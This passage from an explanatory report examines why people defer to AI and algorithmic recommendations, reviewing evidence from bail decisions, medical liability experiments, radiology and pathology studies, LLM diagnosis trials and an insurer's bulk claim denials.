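| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Doubling every gain and loss makes independent judgement the better choice again, because the effort of checking matters less by comparison. The size of the stake and its balance can therefore have opposite effects. Reviewers have more reason to check if their employer raises all penalties equally, but publicly punishing a clerk for a bad override gives her colleagues a reason to approve.

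A reviewer can also defer after checking if she is blamed more for wrongly overriding the AI than for wrongly accepting its answer. On a yes-or-no question where both mistakes carry a penalty of 1, she should override the AI whenever she thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrong override rises to 3, she should override only when she is more than three-quarters sure that the AI is wrong. A clerk who is 60% sure would therefore approve a figure she thinks is probably wrong. She does this to protect herself, like the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. An observer could mistake her behavior for strong automation bias, even though she does not have exaggerated faith in the AI.

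### Judges who follow recommendations

Bail decisions are a good place to look for this behaviour because the public notices only some of a judge's mistakes. Newspapers may name a judge if a defendant she released attacks someone, but nobody finds out if she jails a defendant who would have caused no trouble.

Albright (2023), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright separates this effect from that of the algorithm's risk prediction, so the judges were responding to more than new information about the defendant. She attributes the effect to the protection from blame that a lenient recommendation gives a judge. If the defendant commits a violent crime, the judge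 can point out that the algorithm also favoured release.

This is the best field evidence that people defer to a recommendation partly because they face milder consequences for mistakes when they follow one. It comes from professionals making real decisions that could affect their reputations. However, the judges' motives are inferred from their decisions. A recommendation may also have reminded them of an option they would otherwise have overlooked, or saved them from having to find their own reasons for it.

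The result does not show overreliance either. Judges may have been right to release many of the defendants they released because of a recommendation. In that case, the algorithm corrected a distortion caused by blame, since judges who fear headlines will jail too many people. Protection from blame can improve decisions when the recommendation is good, but it also removes a reason to resist a bad one.

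The protection from blame that judges get by following a recommendation may not last. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that a Kentucky law requiring judges to consider risk assessments changed bail practice considerably at first, but the change eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Judges who mainly wanted protection from blame would have had good reason to keep following the recommendations, so either the protection was weaker than it first seemed or habit mattered more.

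### Doctors before a jury

For doctors, uneven blame can mean a lawsuit. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 American adults judge an imaginary doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation.

When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. That is unsurprising, because a doctor who rejected it had departed from both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants judged the doctor no less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment than for accepting it. Following normal practice is usually a doctor's best defence, but the AI's contrary advice seems to have weakened it.

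Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of mistake more directly in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Their 1,334 participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had found the problem and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
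| The AI had missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| No AI | 56% | 65% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI clearly increased the blame on the radiologist. Radiologists who made the same mistake as the AI were blamed about as much as those who had no AI, and the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

Whether a gap of this size would change a doctor's behaviour depends on how much better she is than the AI. If we use the share of jurors siding with the patient to measure how bad a mistake is for the doctor, a wrong override is about 1.5 times as bad as a wrong acceptance for the brain bleed and 1.2 times as bad for the cancer. In the worked example, the reviewer who is right 90% of the time would start accepting the AI's answer only at a ratio of about 2.9, but if she were right 85% of the time, a ratio of about 1.4 would be enough. Fear of blame should therefore matter most to reviewers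 who are only slightly better than the AI, whose deference also does the least harm on average.

Mock jurors are an imperfect guide to real trials because they read a short description alone, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating. Bernstein and colleagues also found that telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more forgiving towards a radiologist who had dismissed a correct alarm. A competent defence lawyer would presumably raise the false-alarm rate in court.

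### Blame for relying on a machine

Some evidence points the other way. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007) found that people thought less of a doctor's ability if she used a computer aid than if she made the diagnosis without one. A doctor who cares about her patients' opinion therefore has a reason to avoid the aid, or at least to keep quiet about using it. The participants were judging a doctor's skill rather than a mistake, but a doctor can also have a personal stake in not being known for relying on a computer.

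The law can also punish reliance on AI. Kupfer and colleagues warn that rejected job applicants could claim that a company screened them out by automated profiling, on the grounds that nobody properly reviewed the AI's ratings. Accepting the ratings unchecked would then be riskier for the company than reviewing them, but it would be riskier for the recruiter only if the company passed the blame on to her.

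The last row of the earlier table describes such a reviewer. She loses 3 for a wrong acceptance and 1 for a wrong override, so accepting without checking is worth only 0.20 and she examines every case. But she would then overrule the AI whenever she thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that it was wrong, including many cases where she thought it was probably right. She would let fewer wrong recommendations through but reject more right ones.

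## Professionals compared with paid online participants

Doctors can lose their licences and reputations, while someone paid a few pounds to review invented cases online has almost nothing to lose. If a low personal stake causes overreliance, professionals should accept fewer wrong recommendations than paid online participants. The comparison also helps in judging how far the experiments apply to real workplaces. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* examined 22 studies, 20 of which used laypeople or online workers. In about half of the 22, the researchers acknowledged that the tasks had little to do with their participants' expertise or stakes.

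### Where researchers found automation bias

The main evidence for the prediction comes from Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. They looked at the studies' participants and tasks to try to explain why some studies of AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations find automation bias and others don't.

| Participants and task | Studies that found automation bias | Studies that did not |
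|---|---|---|
| Online workers, on a task in which they had no stake or knowledge | 5 | 0 |
| People trained in the field, on a task unlike their own work | 2 | 0 |
| People trained in the field, on a task like their own work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

In their survey, Ziadeh and Knoche write that nine studies found automation bias, but they list one study twice, so the list has only eight. Their three groups contain those eight and two more. The table uses all ten. Without the two extra studies, the middle column would read 4, 2 and 2, and the pattern would be the same.

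Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. That fits the prediction, but professionals and online participants differ in too many ways to establish it. An online worker who guesses whether a defendant will reoffend has no training in criminal justice, has never done the task before, loses nothing by being wrong and earns more per hour if she hurries. A doctor who reviews a scan in her own specialty differs from her in all these respects. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are hard to check. Because experts are difficult to recruit, studies of them tend to be small and can easily miss a real effect.

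The middle row comes closest to separating stake from expertise. Its participants included medical students who labelled medical articles by topic. They knew something about the subject but had no reason to care about the labels, and they still showed automation bias. However, this row contains only two studies, and students who know medicine may not be good at labelling articles.

To isolate the effect of the stakes, researchers would have to keep the people and the task the same. For example, radiologists could review the same kind of scan once as an exercise and once for patients awaiting a diagnosis. Ziadeh and Knoche report no such comparison.

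### Experts and laypeople on the same task

Other researchers have given the same task to people with different levels of expertise. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a 2026 experiment led by Orson Xu. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. The explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

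All of these people were taking part in an experiment, so differences in what they could lose probably don't explain the results. Doctors may have found a wrong diagnosis more embarrassing than laypeople did, but medical students presumably did too. Xu's explanation is that an expert can compare the AI's reasons with what she already knows, whereas a less experienced user may treat those reasons as part of the evidence.

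The doctors were worse at resisting wrong advice when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement. Their knowledge and stake were the same in either order, so neither can explain the difference.

Expertise gave a smaller advantage in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compares tutors with online participants on a tutoring task. When a wrong AI suggestion appeared without an explanation, tutors gave the wrong answer 66.0% of the time and online participants 75.5% (p = 0.034). When the AI also gave a written explanation, the two groups did not differ significantly. Written explanations increased overreliance overall, so their fluency may have reduced the tutors' advantage.

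Professionals may also resist wrong advice because they take less advice of any kind. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) applies the same measures to non-experts answering art questions and professionals answering dermatology questions.

| | Non-experts, art | Professionals, dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after seeing wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
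| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 66.6% | 85.1% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 30.6% | 10.0% |

The professionals were less often misled by wrong AI advice than the paid online participants, but they were also less often helped by correct advice. They seem to have used the advice less overall, rather than been better at telling good advice from bad. The tasks and the AI's advice also differed between the groups, so the table can't show that professional training caused the difference. But the result agrees with earlier research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. A hospital that counted only how often experts accepted the AI's errors would therefore overestimate the benefit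 of expert review, because it would miss the correct advice they rejected.

### Wrong advice in the cockpit and the clinic

Airline pilots have an unusually large personal stake because they are on the aircraft. Yet in the 1990s simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues that tested accountability, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed that the engine was normal. Many later remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. The study concerns cockpit automation, but it was early evidence that professionals also follow wrong advice. It can't show what the pilots would have done in the air, because their lives weren't at risk in the simulator.

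In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which describes how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
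|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists put more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion in the wrong category. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each drop comes from losing the help of a right suggestion. A wrong category does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, because the scale has several levels. The mammograms dated from 2017 to 2019, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

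Experience seems to protect radiologists better against false alarms than against false reassurance, which is the more dangerous mistake for a patient with cancer. When the AI suggested too high a category, the average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced radiologists. But according to Romeo and Conti, errors of omission were similar in all three groups.

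A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, also found that false alarms mainly misled inexperienced readers. These readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both cases. The study had only nine readers, so a few people's habits could explain much of the difference.

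Pathologists were more resistant in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026). The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They worked alone the first time and saw an AI's estimate when they repeated the task two weeks later. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone agreed with a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected a mistake. The AI also brought estimates closer to the truth on average.

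The 7% probably makes the pathologists look more resistant than they were. The 560 estimates include cases where the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong, so wrong advice could not have spoiled a right answer. If wrong advice had contradicted a right answer in 140 of the 560 cases, for example, the participants would have given in 27% of the time. But some of them might have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how many. The images came from public research datasets, so these mistakes could not affect patients either.

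*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) shows how much a person's unaided answer matters. In 93 cases, a pathologist working with the AI gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. The pathologist had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of these cases, and right in the other 12. Across the trial, 477 of 5,264 diagnoses went from wrong to right with the AI's help.

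Wrong advice from a language model did more harm in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the difference on the other three was about 37 points.

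All of the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course may have reduced their deference to the AI, but it clearly did not eliminate it. The trial could not measure the course's effect because it had no untrained group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT and that the cases were fictitious, so again no patient could come to harm.

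### Insurance claims signed off in seconds

The professionals in these medical experiments worked on old images or invented patients, so they, like the paid online participants, had little at stake. Their overreliance on AI shows that training alone does not prevent it, but this is not evidence against the idea that low stakes cause overreliance. Evidence from real work is harder to find, and organisations rarely publish how long their reviewers spend on a case.

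Cigna, the insurer where Debby Day reviewed patients' cases, is an exception. Rucker and Armstrong, the journalists who told her story, also reported on a program that picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis and let Cigna's doctors deny them in bulk. According to the company records they describe, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

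The records establish how many claims the doctors denied and how long they took. Former Cigna doctors also alleged that they and their colleagues signed the denials without opening the patients' files. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients may still have to pay the bill if the insurer rejects a claim after treatment.

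Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so these doctors were almost certainly deferring to the program. Whether they relied on it too much depends on how many of the denials were wrong, and we can't tell that from the time records. The program applied a simple matching rule and was not AI in the modern sense.

The case fits the prediction because the doctors had little to lose from a wrong denial, while a patient might face a large bill. But Cigna had also given the doctors a tool for signing many claims at once and, by Day's account, pressed them to work fast. Even a doctor who cared deeply about accuracy would have had trouble reading 300,000 files. Either low stakes or a high workload could therefore explain the doctors' behaviour, and the employer controls both.

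### Knowledge, time pressure and a record of good advice

Deference can vary widely among people who have equally little at stake. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then saw advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

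People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with somewhat more and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. Everyone was given the same national security story and no real aircraft was in danger, so personal stake can't easily explain these differences.

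These rates understate how often people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted a participant's first answer in about half of the rounds, regardless of how accurate that participant was. A switching rate of 25% would then mean that people switched in about half of all disagreements. The rates also combine switches to right and wrong answers, so they measure deference, not overreliance. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions about AI entirely correctly, so the top of the curve is based on relatively few people.

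The radiologists' experience reflects knowledge of the task, which is different from knowledge of AI. Both seem to matter. In the aircraft survey, people who had done better in the practice rounds switched less often. Romeo and Conti describe a study of heart recordings by Bond and colleagues (2018), in which a wrong automated diagnosis reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 41.7% among doctors specialising in cardiology and from 86.4% to 27.4% among other doctors. Task knowledge therefore has more consistent support than the other rival explanations, although even specialists accepted many errors.

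Time pressure had a smaller effect on the pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues gave them a ten-second countdown for half of the images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). Nineteen right answers became wrong in each condition, but these wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

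Experience made a larger difference on the same scale. Each step up through four levels of professional experience was associated with 0.06 less reliance, so a pathologist with more than 15 years in the field would rely on the AI about 0.18 less than one with under five. But only two participants had under five years of experience, and the researchers could not randomly assign experience as they could the countdown. They also point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because of their caseload rather than an on-screen clock. A ten-second limit on one image may not have the same effect as a backlog of images at the end of a shift.

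Workload may also change how people respond to risk. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Sato and colleagues (2020) in which people in a high-risk condition trusted a warning system more than others did, particularly when they were busy, even though it was right only 70% of the time. They still monitored the system effectively. Their greater trust doesn't fit the prediction well, because higher risk should have made them more sceptical.

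A reviewer may also defer because the AI has usually been right. In the mammography study, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which *Augmentation or erosion?* says served to establish the system's credibility. Suppose a radiologist began by considering every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she could tell that the first ten suggestions were right, her best estimate of the system's accuracy would then be 11/12, or about 92%. Its accuracy on the next 40 mammograms was only 70%. A system that is right 70% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right, so she would have had good reason to trust it more than its later accuracy justified.

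A larger stake would not correct that estimate. Better information about the AI's reliability might help her more, as it apparently did for doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a coloured light and a score that rated each recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

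The doctors in both groups had the same stake, so people can become better at handling wrong advice without having more to lose. However, the light was based on three other AI models' ratings of the recommendation, so it did more than remind doctors to be careful. They could do better by deferring to the light instead of to ChatGPT. An employer using such a system would need to know how often the light was wrong.

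Beliefs about an AI's reliability don't fully explain deference either. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the doctors gave these patients more doses, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average, yet accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it is plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. Of these reasons, a larger personal stake would weaken only the appeal of saving effort.
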